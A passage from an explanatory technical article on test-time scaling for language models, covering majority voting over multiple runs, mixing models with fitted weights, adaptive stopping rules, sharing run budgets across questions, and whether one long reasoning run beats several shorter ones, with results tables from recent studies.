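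A mixture of GPT-OSS-20B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which scored 83.3% by itself, also reached 93.3%. On the last problem, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 240, in 14 of 85 runs, but it gave 188 more often. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 48 of 160 runs, more often than any other answer. In a mixture with 70% of the runs from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning, 240 won the vote. Phi-4-reasoning's own vote missed three problems that GPT-OSS-20B got right, but its share of the mixture was too small to change those answers.

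On GPQA Diamond, Komiyama and colleagues mixed five models and found that the mixture beat each of them once it used at least five runs. About 95% of the runs came from three models with similar accuracy when each was given unlimited votes on its own (72.2%, 72.7% and 73.2%), so mixing them lost little accuracy.

### Choosing the weights

A model's weight in these mixtures is the share of runs it supplies. If we know the answer to a question, we can calculate which weights make the right answer win the vote. Suppose model A gives the right answer in 20% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 30%, while model B gives the right answer in 30% and that wrong answer in 10%. If a share w of the runs comes from A, the right answer gets 0.3 − 0.1w of the votes and the wrong one gets 0.1 + 0.2w, so the right answer wins if w is below two thirds. For another question, the right answer might win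 only if w is above one half.

The method looks for the weights that satisfy as many questions as possible. With more than two models or several wrong answers, the condition for each question becomes a set of inequalities:

Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(right answer) > Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(a), for every wrong answer a

Here wᵢ is the weight of model i, and pᵢ is the share of its runs that give a particular answer. Standard optimisation software can find the best weights for about ten models and a thousand questions. Often a range of weights is equally good. The method then picks the point deepest inside that range, so that the result depends less on which runs were sampled.

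Weights that suit one set of questions may not suit another. To test this, Komiyama and colleagues formed all 165 possible groups of three from 11 models, fitted the weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 groups (64%) and did worse in the other 59. The 106 include ties, which are likely on an exam with 30 problems, so the share of groups that gained is probably smaller. The groups also overlap, since each model appears in 45 of them. However, the comparison is strict, because a user could not have known in advance which member would do best on AIME 2025.

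Other ways of choosing weights did not consistently improve results on Kohli's panel. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on a separate part of the data raised the score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the other three benchmarks unchanged. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges raised RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The ideal weights for independent voters don't apply when voters share mistakes, and it is hard to estimate the correlations well enough to correct for them.

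A reasonable way to check whether a mixture helps on a new task is to fit the mixture's weights on some questions with known answers, then compare it with the best single model on other such questions. If the mixture does no better, the extra models aren't helping.

### Letting another model overrule the vote

A second model can also be used to check the first. Ma and Zhang tried this in the same study that used extra runs and programs to correct a vote. They tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on 150 problems from five contests held in 2025 and 2026. One model, the base, was run 16 times to produce the vote, and another, the helper, was run eight times. As with the extra runs and programs, a new answer replaced the vote only if enough of the helper's eight runs agreed on it.

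They call a replacement a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a regression if it does the reverse. Swapping one wrong answer for another has no effect on the score, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

A method that corrects ten wrong answers and spoils eight right ones has the same net gain as one that corrects two and spoils none, so both counts matter.

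In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the runs had produced the correct answer. Choosing differently among the existing answers can't fix these cases, but a program or another model might supply the correct one.

Programs did this without spoiling any right answers when at least six of the eight had to agree, but they acted on only a small share of the errors. The table shows what happened at that threshold when the vote was wrong:

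| What the eight programs did | Share of wrong votes |
|---|---|
| Fewer than six gave a usable answer | 40.1% |
| Their answers were too divided | 35.6% |
| At least six agreed on a new answer | 17.8% |
| At least six agreed with the wrong vote | 6.5% |

About two thirds of the new answers were right. Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output never changed a vote, but the gain came from only five different questions.

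A more accurate helper model corrected far more answers than programs did. When at least five of its eight runs had to agree, it corrected 9.0 answers per 100 cases and made fewer than 0.5 correct answers wrong. A less accurate helper model made more answers wrong than it corrected when at least five or six runs had to agree. When at least seven or all eight had to agree, it corrected slightly more than it made wrong, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

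These gains are measured against the weaker model's vote, and a user who has access to the stronger model could simply use that. Ma and Zhang therefore compared each combination with a plain vote over the helper's eight runs. Here are the three pairs in which the helper was the stronger model:

| Base, 16 runs | Helper, 8 runs | Helper's own vote | Combined, 5 of 8 must agree | Combined, 6 of 8 must agree |
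|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (69.6%) | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (69.6%) | Qwen3-30B | 84.0% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (81.3%) | Qwen3-30B | 84.0% | 86.0% | 84.7% |

Adding DeepSeek-R1-8B to either of the stronger models lowered the score, even though the combination used 24 runs instead of eight. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B together scored 2 points higher than eight runs of Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval was −0.4 to +4.7, so the gain isn't established. These two models were also the closest in accuracy.

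The rule limits the combination's performance because it keeps the weaker model's answer whenever the stronger model's runs are divided. A vote that pooled all 24 runs might have done better or worse. The results show that a weaker model's vote is a poor default, but they don't rule out gains from weighted mixtures like those of Komiyama and colleagues.

Using a stronger model as a judge also gave mixed results. In an earlier round of tests, Ma and Zhang let GPT-OSS-120B choose among the five most common answers from DeepSeek-R1-8B. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions.

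### When a model combines the answers

A program can show several models' answers to another model and ask it for a final answer, instead of counting votes. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested this on 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of factual questions that take several steps to answer. The combining model scored 46.5% without seeing any other answers. Kim then showed it answers from two groups of three models, one weaker and one stronger.

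| What the combining model saw | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three models' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the stronger group, the combining model was 6.7 points more accurate when shown three different answers than when shown one, and 3.3 points more accurate than when shown three copies of that one. With the weaker group, three different answers beat three copies by 2.7 points but did worse than a single answer or no answers at all. Repeating an answer helped with the stronger group and hurt with the weaker one, so the apparent benefit of mixing depends on whether a paper compares it with a single answer or with repeated copies.

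Replacing the weaker group with the stronger one added 20.5 points, several times as much as any gain from mixing. The stronger models also had more room to reason before answering, so the choice of models doesn't explain the whole improvement. Kim compared against copies of an answer, and three fresh runs of one strong model might have closed some of the remaining gap.

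## How many runs are enough, and what do they cost?

A few runs usually give more than half of the gain from voting. The rest comes from the minority of questions on which the model's top two answers are almost equally common. Stopping early on the other questions saves most of the compute, but it can make the user wait longer.

### What N runs cost

A server can read the prompt once, keep the intermediate results and start every run of a vote from them. Each run still has to write its own answer, so the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the number of runs. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 5,000, one run processes 6,000 tokens and ten runs process 51,000, or 8.5 times as many. With a prompt of 50,000 tokens and answers of 500, ten runs process only about 9% more tokens than one. Someone who sends ten separate requests to a commercial service may still pay for the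 prompt ten times.

Reasoning models write long answers, so N runs take nearly N times as much compute as one. Fu and colleagues report that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but it took 511 extra runs per question and about 100 million extra tokens in total. That is about four more correct answers on 30 problems, or roughly 24 million extra tokens for each.

Doing the runs in parallel saves time but not compute. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, found that 128 parallel runs took only two to three times as long as one run on their hardware. Parallel runs also have to share the chip's memory, since each one keeps its own intermediate results.

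When runs happen in parallel, the vote has to wait for the slowest one. If four runs take 20, 25, 30 and 60 seconds, a parallel vote takes 60 seconds, while running them one after another takes 135. The chance of getting at least one slow run grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of taking twice as long as usual, ten runs include a slow one 40% of the time, and 128 runs almost always do.

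### Why each extra run adds less

The number of runs a vote needs depends mainly on the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. Each run adds one to the leader's margin with probability p₁, subtracts one with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After N runs the margin averages N × g, where g = p₁ − p₂, but its random variation grows only with the square root of N. For a 95% chance that the leader is ahead, a vote needs about

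N ≈ 2.7 × (p₁ + p₂ − g²)/g²

Suppose a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%. The gap is 0.4, and the formula gives about 14 runs (the exact figure is 15). On the earlier counting question, where the model's answers had shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the gap is 0.1 and the vote needs about 190 runs. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

A program that doesn't know these shares needs more runs, because it has to establish which answer leads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give the average number for a rule that keeps its chance of picking the wrong leader below δ on every question:

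runs ≈ 4 × (average of p₁ and p₂)/g² × ln(1/δ)

The approximation is most accurate for small gaps and very small error rates. At δ = 5%, it gives about 37 runs for the first question and 420 for the second.

Most questions have wide gaps, so the first few runs decide the answer. The table compares a single run with votes of five runs and of unlimited runs on AIME 2025, using results from Komiyama and colleagues.

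| Model | One run | Five runs | Unlimited | Share of the gain from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 71% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 71% |

The five-run scores have margins of error of one to three points, so the last column is approximate.

How much a larger vote helps depends on the problem. GPT-OSS-20B got 18 of the 30 problems right in more than 80% of its runs, and a small vote is enough for those. It got another seven right in 53% to 73% of runs. On two more, the right answer was the most common one but appeared in only 42% and 20% of runs, so a vote may need dozens or hundreds of runs to find it. On the last three problems, the most common answer was wrong.

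Adding runs to a vote mainly settles questions with narrower gaps. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of questions still unsettled after N runs is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Feng, Alonso and colleagues (2025) also found in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the error from a limited number of runs follows a power law.

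### Runs that change nothing

Giving every question the same number of runs wastes many of them. Wang, Zhang and Wang measured this waste for four small open models on seven tests, including mathematics, science questions and web research. They generated 256 runs per question and estimated the accuracy of every vote size up to 128. They repeated this with a reward model that picks one run, and with a hypothetical chooser that always picks a right answer if any run gives one.

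For each question, they divided the smallest number of runs at which its accuracy peaked by the number of runs per question that maximised accuracy on the whole test. The result is the share of a common budget that the question needs. If accuracy on the whole test is highest with 100 runs per question and one question's accuracy peaks at 5, that question needs 5% of that budget.

On average, questions used half of the budget or less in 78 of the 84 combinations of model, test and method. With voting, the average ranged from 6% to 50% of the budget. It exceeded 100% in five combinations, all with the reward model. In those five, accuracy on the whole test peaked at a small number of runs, although some questions would have benefited from more.

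These figures overstate the waste for a practical user. On a test, accuracy may peak at 120 runs but be almost as high at 20, so a user who stops at 20 wastes far fewer runs. Some individual figures are also doubtful. The 6% figure is for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, but the paper's breakdown by question type implies at least 12%.

That breakdown sorts questions by how a vote's accuracy changes as runs are added. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on two tests, with the average number of runs at which accuracy peaked for each type of question.

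| Type of question | MATH-500, share | MATH-500, best number of runs | AIME 2025, share | AIME 2025, best number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 63% | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| Never right | 4% | 1 | 27% | 1 |
| Falling towards zero | 3% | 1.3 | 10% | 6.3 |
| Rising towards 100% | 29% | 52.1 | 47% | 49.5 |
| No clear trend | 2% | 14.2 | 10% | 23.3 |

Nearly all the gain comes from questions whose accuracy rises with more runs. On MATH-500, accuracy on these questions rose by an average of 22 points between one run and 128, which added about 6.4 points to the overall score. Questions whose accuracy fell took away only about 0.2 points. The best number of runs for the whole test is therefore large, although about two thirds of the questions need only one.

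### Stopping when the leader is clear

A vote can stop as soon as the remaining runs can't change the winner, which saves runs without reducing accuracy. In a nine-run vote on a yes/no question, that happens once one answer has five votes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the vote ends after five or six runs in about 89% of cases.

Stopping sooner means accepting a small risk that the leader would have changed. Komiyama and colleagues use a Bayesian rule, which calculates how likely it is that the current leader is the model's most common answer:

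1. Run the model once and add its answer to the count.
2. Give each answer seen so far a weight of its votes plus one, and give all unseen answers together a weight of 0.3.
3. Calculate the probability P that the leader has the largest true share, using the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of shares.
4. Calculate the strength of the evidence, s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers seen.
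5. Stop if this exceeds a threshold or the number of runs reaches a limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and the limit is 100 runs. The table applies the rule to two sequences of votes, one unanimous and one in which the leader gets three of every five votes.

| Unanimous votes | Evidence | Split votes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 14 | 3–2 | 4 |
| 2–0 | 37 | 6–4 | 5 |
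| 3–0 | 89 | 12–8 | 8 |
| 4–0 | 204 | 24–16 | 17 |
| | | 60–40 | 85 |

After three identical answers, the probability that this answer is the most common one is 98.9%, slightly too low to stop. The fourth identical answer raises the evidence above 100, and the program stops. The split sequence reaches the limit of 100 runs without passing the threshold, so the program returns the answer that appeared most often. A threshold of 30 would have stopped the unanimous sequence after two runs.

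With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the rule matched a fixed vote of 10 runs using three runs on average, and a fixed vote of 100 using about ten. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of runs, because it mostly skips runs on easy questions, where answers are short.

An earlier rule, Adaptive-Consistency (2023), compares only the two leading answers and stops when the runner-up is unlikely to be the more common one. If every split between the two is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the runner-up is really ahead is 1 in 16 after three identical votes and 1 in 32 after four. With a 95% requirement, this rule would also stop at 4–0. Komiyama and colleagues found that their rule was never worse than this one and was better in several cases.

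Other stopping rules use different evidence. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), one stops when the last few answers all agree, and another adds the model's token probabilities to the vote counts. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced the second rule and compared it with counting votes alone. With Google's Gemma3-27B on GSM8K, the rule used 41% less compute, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.5%. DeepConf also ends individual runs partway when their confidence drops. A simpler rule stops once an answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

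Huang and colleagues take more information from each run. On a multiple-choice question, the model gives every option a probability just before it writes its answer. In one recorded run, Llama-3.2-3B gave the four options 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. Their method uses all four numbers, while an ordinary vote records only the option drawn. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the method needed 46% to 96% fewer runs than rules that use only the answers, with the largest reductions where the gap was narrowest.

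The saving depends on runs still giving some probability to more than one option when they reach the answer. Huang and colleagues prove that there is no saving if every run puts all its probability on one option. Runs may come close to this after long reasoning, as Bahuguna's results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest.

### Fewer runs can mean a longer wait

Most of these rules check the votes after each run, so the runs must happen one after another. Wang, Zhang and Wang used Qwen3-4B on GPQA to compare Adaptive-Consistency with a vote that started all its runs together. They also tested their own method, which sets the number of runs before any start. When the model reads a question, a small network uses the model's internal signals to predict how many runs it needs. The table gives memory and time relative to the full parallel vote.

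| Method | Peak memory | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in parallel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65.2% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 0.21 | 2.11 | 65.0% |
| Number of runs predicted first | 0.27 | 0.46 | 65.2% |

Adaptive-Consistency took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as the full vote on all seven tests with this model. Predicting the number of runs took 0.4 to 0.8 times as long as the full vote, including the time to train the small network, and changed accuracy by less than one point. This method needs access to the model's internal signals, which rules out most commercial services.

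Wang, Zhang and Wang measured the time for each question. On a busy server, skipped runs also leave capacity for other users, so a slow rule can still be worthwhile if nobody is waiting for the answer. A compromise is to start a few runs together and check the votes between batches. With four runs per batch, the unanimous question above would need one batch and the split one would need 25.

### Sharing a budget across questions

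A stopping rule decides when to stop on each question separately, so the total number of runs is uncertain until the work is finished. Someone with a thousand questions and a fixed number of runs may prefer to divide the runs among the questions, giving more to those that need them.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, starts with two runs per question. If the two answers agree, the question gets no more runs. The questions whose answers disagree share the remaining runs equally. With 16 runs for four questions, the first round uses eight. If the answers disagree on two questions, each of those gets four more runs, for a total of six votes instead of the four it would get from an even split.

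Nguyen compared this with six alternatives at an average of four runs per question. The three most relevant are Adaptive-Consistency, a fixed four runs for every question, and PETS, which gives each new run to the question where it is estimated to help most. The table shows average accuracy over five tests of mathematics and logic.

| Model | One run | Four runs each | Adaptive-Consistency | PETS | Two runs, then share |
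|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.8% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 59.8% | 61.8% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 69.3% | 73.1% |

Sharing beat equal treatment by 1.5 to 3.1 points. It also beat Adaptive-Consistency on the three smaller models and fell slightly behind on the two larger ones. The comparison gave Adaptive-Consistency an advantage, because Nguyen adjusted its threshold for each model and test until it averaged four runs. A user with new questions couldn't do this in advance. PETS did badly because it used a quarter of this small budget on a first run for every question. It caught up by 16 runs, at which point sharing no longer had a significant advantage over equal treatment.

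The hardest questions received the most runs but did not gain the most accuracy. On the hardest of five levels in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B received an average of 4.8 runs per question, and its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 22.1%. On the second-easiest level, it received 3.3 runs per question, and its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 69.3%. On the hardest questions, the right answer often doesn't appear in any run.

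Two runs can also agree on a wrong answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes/no question, both runs are wrong in 16% of cases. The method then stops, although a larger vote would probably have been right.

PETS does better with larger budgets. In *PETS*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how many runs it takes for every question's vote to match the result of 64 runs, which stands in for an unlimited vote. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-4B, PETS needed 2,780 runs (14 per question), while giving every question the same number of runs took 11,013 (56 per question). A second version, which receives questions one at a time and sets each question's budget from four trial runs, needed 4,662 runs, compared with 9,520 for equal budgets on the same questions.

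The 75% saving depends on requiring every question to match the 64-run result. When the 2,780 runs that PETS used were split equally among the questions, 96% of questions matched that result, and accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for PETS. Across five models on this test, PETS was between 0.2 points less accurate and 1.0 points more accurate than an equal split of the same number of runs.

Feng and colleagues propose Blend-ASC, which combines adaptive stopping with a budget shared across questions and gives the most runs to the questions whose leading answer is least certain. They report that it needs 6.8 times fewer runs on average than fixed votes and earlier adaptive methods. It has no settings to tune and works with any total budget.

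The vote margin is a good guide to where extra runs can change the winner. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) took 16 runs on each of about 1,000 questions, then 16 more on the 201 questions where the leader was ahead by six votes or fewer. The extra runs changed the winner on 29 of the 90 questions with a margin of two or less (about a third), and on 4 of the other 111 (4%).

### Finding the usual answer sooner

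All of these methods are designed to find the model's most common answer with fewer runs, not to check whether that answer is correct. If a model overlooks a condition in the counting question and answers 47 in 90% of runs, the first four runs all give 47 about 66% of the time. The Bayesian rule then stops with evidence of 204, which strongly supports 47 as the model's usual answer but doesn't show that it is correct.

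Two models made such an error on one AIME 2025 problem, whose answer is 735. GPT-OSS-20B never gave this answer in 85 runs, nor did Phi-4-reasoning in 160. The most common answer from both was 147. No stopping rule or division of the budget could have found 735 in those runs. Liu, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that PETS has the same limit, since extra runs help little when the majority is systematically wrong.

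*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that when the right answer appears but isn't the most common, its chance of winning the vote falls exponentially with the number of runs. Stopping early can therefore be slightly more accurate than a full vote on these questions. When the right answer is the most common, the chance of error falls exponentially instead.

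If a question reaches the stopping rule's limit on runs without a clear leading answer, the program can pass it to a person or a stronger model instead of paying for more votes. This does not catch errors that the model repeats in nearly every run, because the wrong answer takes a clear lead after a few runs and the program stops.

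## Is one longer run better than several shorter ones?

For the same number of tokens, a vote over several complete runs usually beats a single run forced to continue after the model has tried to stop. One longer run does better when the shorter runs have too few tokens to finish the problem, or when rechecking leads the model to correct more wrong answers than it makes right answers wrong. A model can also read its own runs and write a final answer, which sometimes beats a vote.

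### Two ways to spend the same tokens

Suppose a user allows a model 16,000 tokens for one question. The model can use them all in a single run, where each step builds on the last, or in eight independent runs of 2,000 tokens followed by a vote. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls the first option sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling.

A reasoning model normally stops when it has settled on an answer. A program can lengthen the run with budget forcing. Each time the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait". The model then carries on, usually by rechecking its work. The program can also insert the marker early to make the model answer at once.

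### Forcing a run past its stopping point

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested budget forcing on three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In every case, adding more "Wait"s first raised accuracy and then lowered it. The table shows the smallest model's results on GSM8K.

| Use of tokens | Average tokens | Accuracy |
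|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 385 | 82.2% |
| One run, forced a little further | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| One run, forced much further | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Ordinary runs and a vote | about 16,000 | about 92% |

The paper gives several figures for this advantage, all in percentage points. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the vote scored 10.1 points above one ordinary run, and the forced run scored 11.8 points below the ordinary run. The vote therefore beat the forced run by about 22 points, which is one of the paper's headline figures. Another, 47 points, compares the vote with a run forced to use an exact number of tokens.

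The 10.1-point gain is the fairest figure for most users, because nobody has to force a model to continue. But it took about 40 times as many tokens as one ordinary run, while the lightly forced run got about half the gain with three times as many.

The exact-length method also has a fault that makes the 47 points hard to interpret. The program ends the reasoning when the token count reaches the target, even in the middle of a calculation. When asked to simplify √242, one model correctly answered 11√2 with a target of 256 tokens. With a target of 2,048, it was writing out the factors of 242 yet again when the program cut it off, and it answered 2.

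Forcing can also make a model abandon a correct answer even when its output isn't cut off. On a problem about the profit from renovating a house, one model found the right answer, $70,000, and still had it after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered −$10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simplified model. They place all possible answers on a line and use one bell curve for the answers the model gives and another for the reward each answer earns. If the centres of the curves are a distance D apart and their variances add up to V, then

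expected reward = exp(−D²/(2V)) / √(2πV)

The expected reward is highest when V = D². With D = 3, it is 0.004 at V = 1, 0.081 at V = 9 and 0.038 at V = 100. When a model's answers are centered away from the target, spreading them out helps until they are so spread out that few land near it. The measurements fit this picture in one respect, since the answers to GSM8K problems became much more varied as the forced runs grew longer.

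The early gains are real whatever their cause, because the model got about five more problems right in every 100. One paper concludes that they are an illusion because they come from randomness and not from better reasoning. Unlike the tests, the bell curves give credit for near misses.

Raising the token limit on a single run does little on its own. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) raised it from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens without forcing the model to use the extra tokens. The average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on four mathematics tests went from 49.2% to 49.8%. A vote over eight runs of up to 16,000 tokens each, the same total limit, scored 60.4%. The single run usually stopped well before its limit, so the vote probably used far more tokens.

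Wen and colleagues blame tunnel vision, their term for when the first steps of a solution commit the model to a poor approach. They took the openings of wrong solutions to AIME problems and had the model continue from them. The longer the opening, up to 1,600 tokens, the less often the model reached the right answer. Independent runs each start from the question, so one bad opening affects only one vote.

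### When the short runs are too short

Sharma and Chopra (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Sequential Edge*. They had a model attempt a problem, then repeatedly showed it all its work so far and asked it to look for errors and continue. They compared these chains, at three, six and nine steps, with votes over the same number of independent runs, using five models and three tests. The chain won in 43 of 45 comparisons. The table shows the results for six steps or six runs.

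| Model | AIME 2025, chain | AIME 2025, vote | GPQA Diamond, chain | GPQA Diamond, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The token limit probably explains most of the gap. Each step and each independent run could use at most 4,096 tokens. If a solution takes 6,000 tokens, none of six independent runs can finish it, although together they may use 24,576. A chain can finish it in the second step, because the model continues its earlier work. The vote also left out runs without a valid answer, so it often counted fewer than six votes.

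Two comparisons support this explanation. The chain's lead averaged 25 points on AIME, where solutions are long, but only 4 on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.7% here with a six-run vote, but in tests by Komiyama and colleagues it scored 74.4% with a single run and 85.4% with a five-run vote. Even the chain's 60.0% is well below that single-run score, although other settings may also have differed.

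Sharma and Chopra also ran a test on GPQA Diamond in which both methods had to use their whole budget, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The chain led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. This test avoids the problem of unused tokens, but it doesn't show what happens when every independent run has room to finish. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In one table, a six-step chain of GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024, but in another, seven ways of combining the same chain's answers score at most 56.7%, which is also the independent vote's score.

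*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme case, in which the short runs contained no reasoning. Models got a list of words with a number for each, then had to give the running total as words were named one or more at a time. Google's Gemma3-12B either worked through each turn in writing or answered directly many times and took a vote, and both methods used about the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly and did far worse than written reasoning.

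The task requires several steps in order, and a model that answers directly can't write them down. Even much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn without writing out their work. Voting helps little if the model can't do the calculation. Sinha and colleagues note that voting works much better on mathematics, where each run normally includes its reasoning.

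The three studies therefore disagree mainly because they used different kinds of independent runs. These were complete solutions in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, often unfinished ones in Sharma and Chopra's, and bare answers in Sinha and colleagues'. Run length also matters between these extremes. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, ran Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024 with fixed total budgets of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Accuracy varied a lot with how they split each budget into runs, and neither more runs nor longer runs always helped.

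### Correcting answers and spoiling them

The studies also differ in how often the model was right before it continued. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for the effect of revising an answer. If p is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d is the share of right answers it spoils, then

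change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

Revision raises accuracy if p, the share of answers that are right beforehand, is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If r is 20% and d is 10%, the threshold is two thirds, so a model that starts at 40% gains 8 percentage points and one that starts at 80% loses 4. Sharma and Chopra's models often started from an unfinished solution, which left many answers to correct. Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model already had 82% of GSM8K right, so revision could make more of its answers wrong.

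If r and d stayed the same, repeated revision would move accuracy steadily towards r/(r + d). Accuracy on GSM8K instead rose to 87.3% and then fell to 70.3%, so the model must have become worse at correcting wrong answers, or more likely to change right ones to wrong, as its text grew.

Yang and colleagues tested revision on current low-cost models. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% when it wrote one answer, 80.0% when it then criticised and revised that answer, and 86.7% when it wrote three answers and chose one. These methods cost 5.1, 9.6 and 17.6 cents per problem, so the last also used the most computation. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 51.7% with one answer and 50.0% with each of the other methods. With revision, DeepSeek solved two more problems and Qwen solved one fewer, which is too few to show a difference.

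Better evidence for sequential work comes from competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained to reason at length solved about 34% of problems with one run of about 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and refining one solution solved about 49%, compared with 45% for independent solutions. The model's runs were not cut short, and its single-run score left plenty of room for improvement. The best results came from combining the methods, with 16 rounds of refinement in each of up to 16 parallel runs.

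Refinement often stalls because the model keeps returning to the same answers. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of answers an attractor if the process rarely leaves it after entering. In the paper's tests of three refinement methods with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games, an average of 53.8% of chains entered an attractor within the first four rounds.

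An attractor is useful if it holds the right answer. Among pairs of chains that worked on the same question and both ended in attractors, 15.4% had one chain stuck among wrong answers while the other was not. Independent runs can help because each can end up somewhere different.

Rance and colleagues got chains out of attractors by switching between models. The share of problems on which the chains reached the correct answer at any stage was then 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. This figure includes problems where the chain's final answer was wrong.

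### Letting the model read its own runs

Voting uses only the final answers, but a model that reads all its runs may notice from the reasoning that a minority solved the problem correctly. On the earlier counting question, suppose seven runs give 47 and three give 41, so the vote returns 47. A model that reads the runs can see that the majority calculated 33 + 20 − 6 and the minority 33 + 20 − 12. It can then check that subtracting 6 only once leaves the numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 in the count, though the question excludes them. Checking whether to subtract 6 a second time may be easier than thinking to do it.

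ParaThinker trains a model to do this. The model writes up to eight solutions in parallel, each starting with its own marker and written without access to the others, then reads them all and writes a final answer. The program keeps the intermediate results from the first stage, so the model doesn't have to process the solutions again. Wen and colleagues compared this method with voting and with showing a model without this training its own solutions. The table gives average accuracy on the four mathematics tests.

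| Model and solutions | Vote | Untrained reading | ParaThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two | 49.3% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| 1.5B, four | 55.4% | 42.5% | 59.9% |
| 1.5B, eight | 60.4% | 35.7% | 63.2% |
| 7B, two | 67.6% | 57.2% | 71.5% |
| 7B, four | 72.4% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 7B, eight | 76.4% | 57.7% | 77.0% |

Wen and colleagues report average gains over voting of 4.3 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. These averages include the rows with two solutions, where a vote can't beat a single run. With eight solutions, the gains are 2.8 and 0.6 points.

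ParaThinker can also be combined with voting. On AIME 2024, a vote over 16 ordinary runs of the small model scored 47.8%. When 16 solutions were divided into four groups and the model wrote one answer from each group, a vote over those four answers scored 53.0%.

The system stops all the solutions as soon as the first one finishes. With eight solutions, this scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, while waiting for half or all of them to finish scored 42.5%. Wen and colleagues think that keeping the solutions the same length stops any one of them from dominating the final answer. Stopping early also saves time, and the total wait was only about 7% longer than for a single run.

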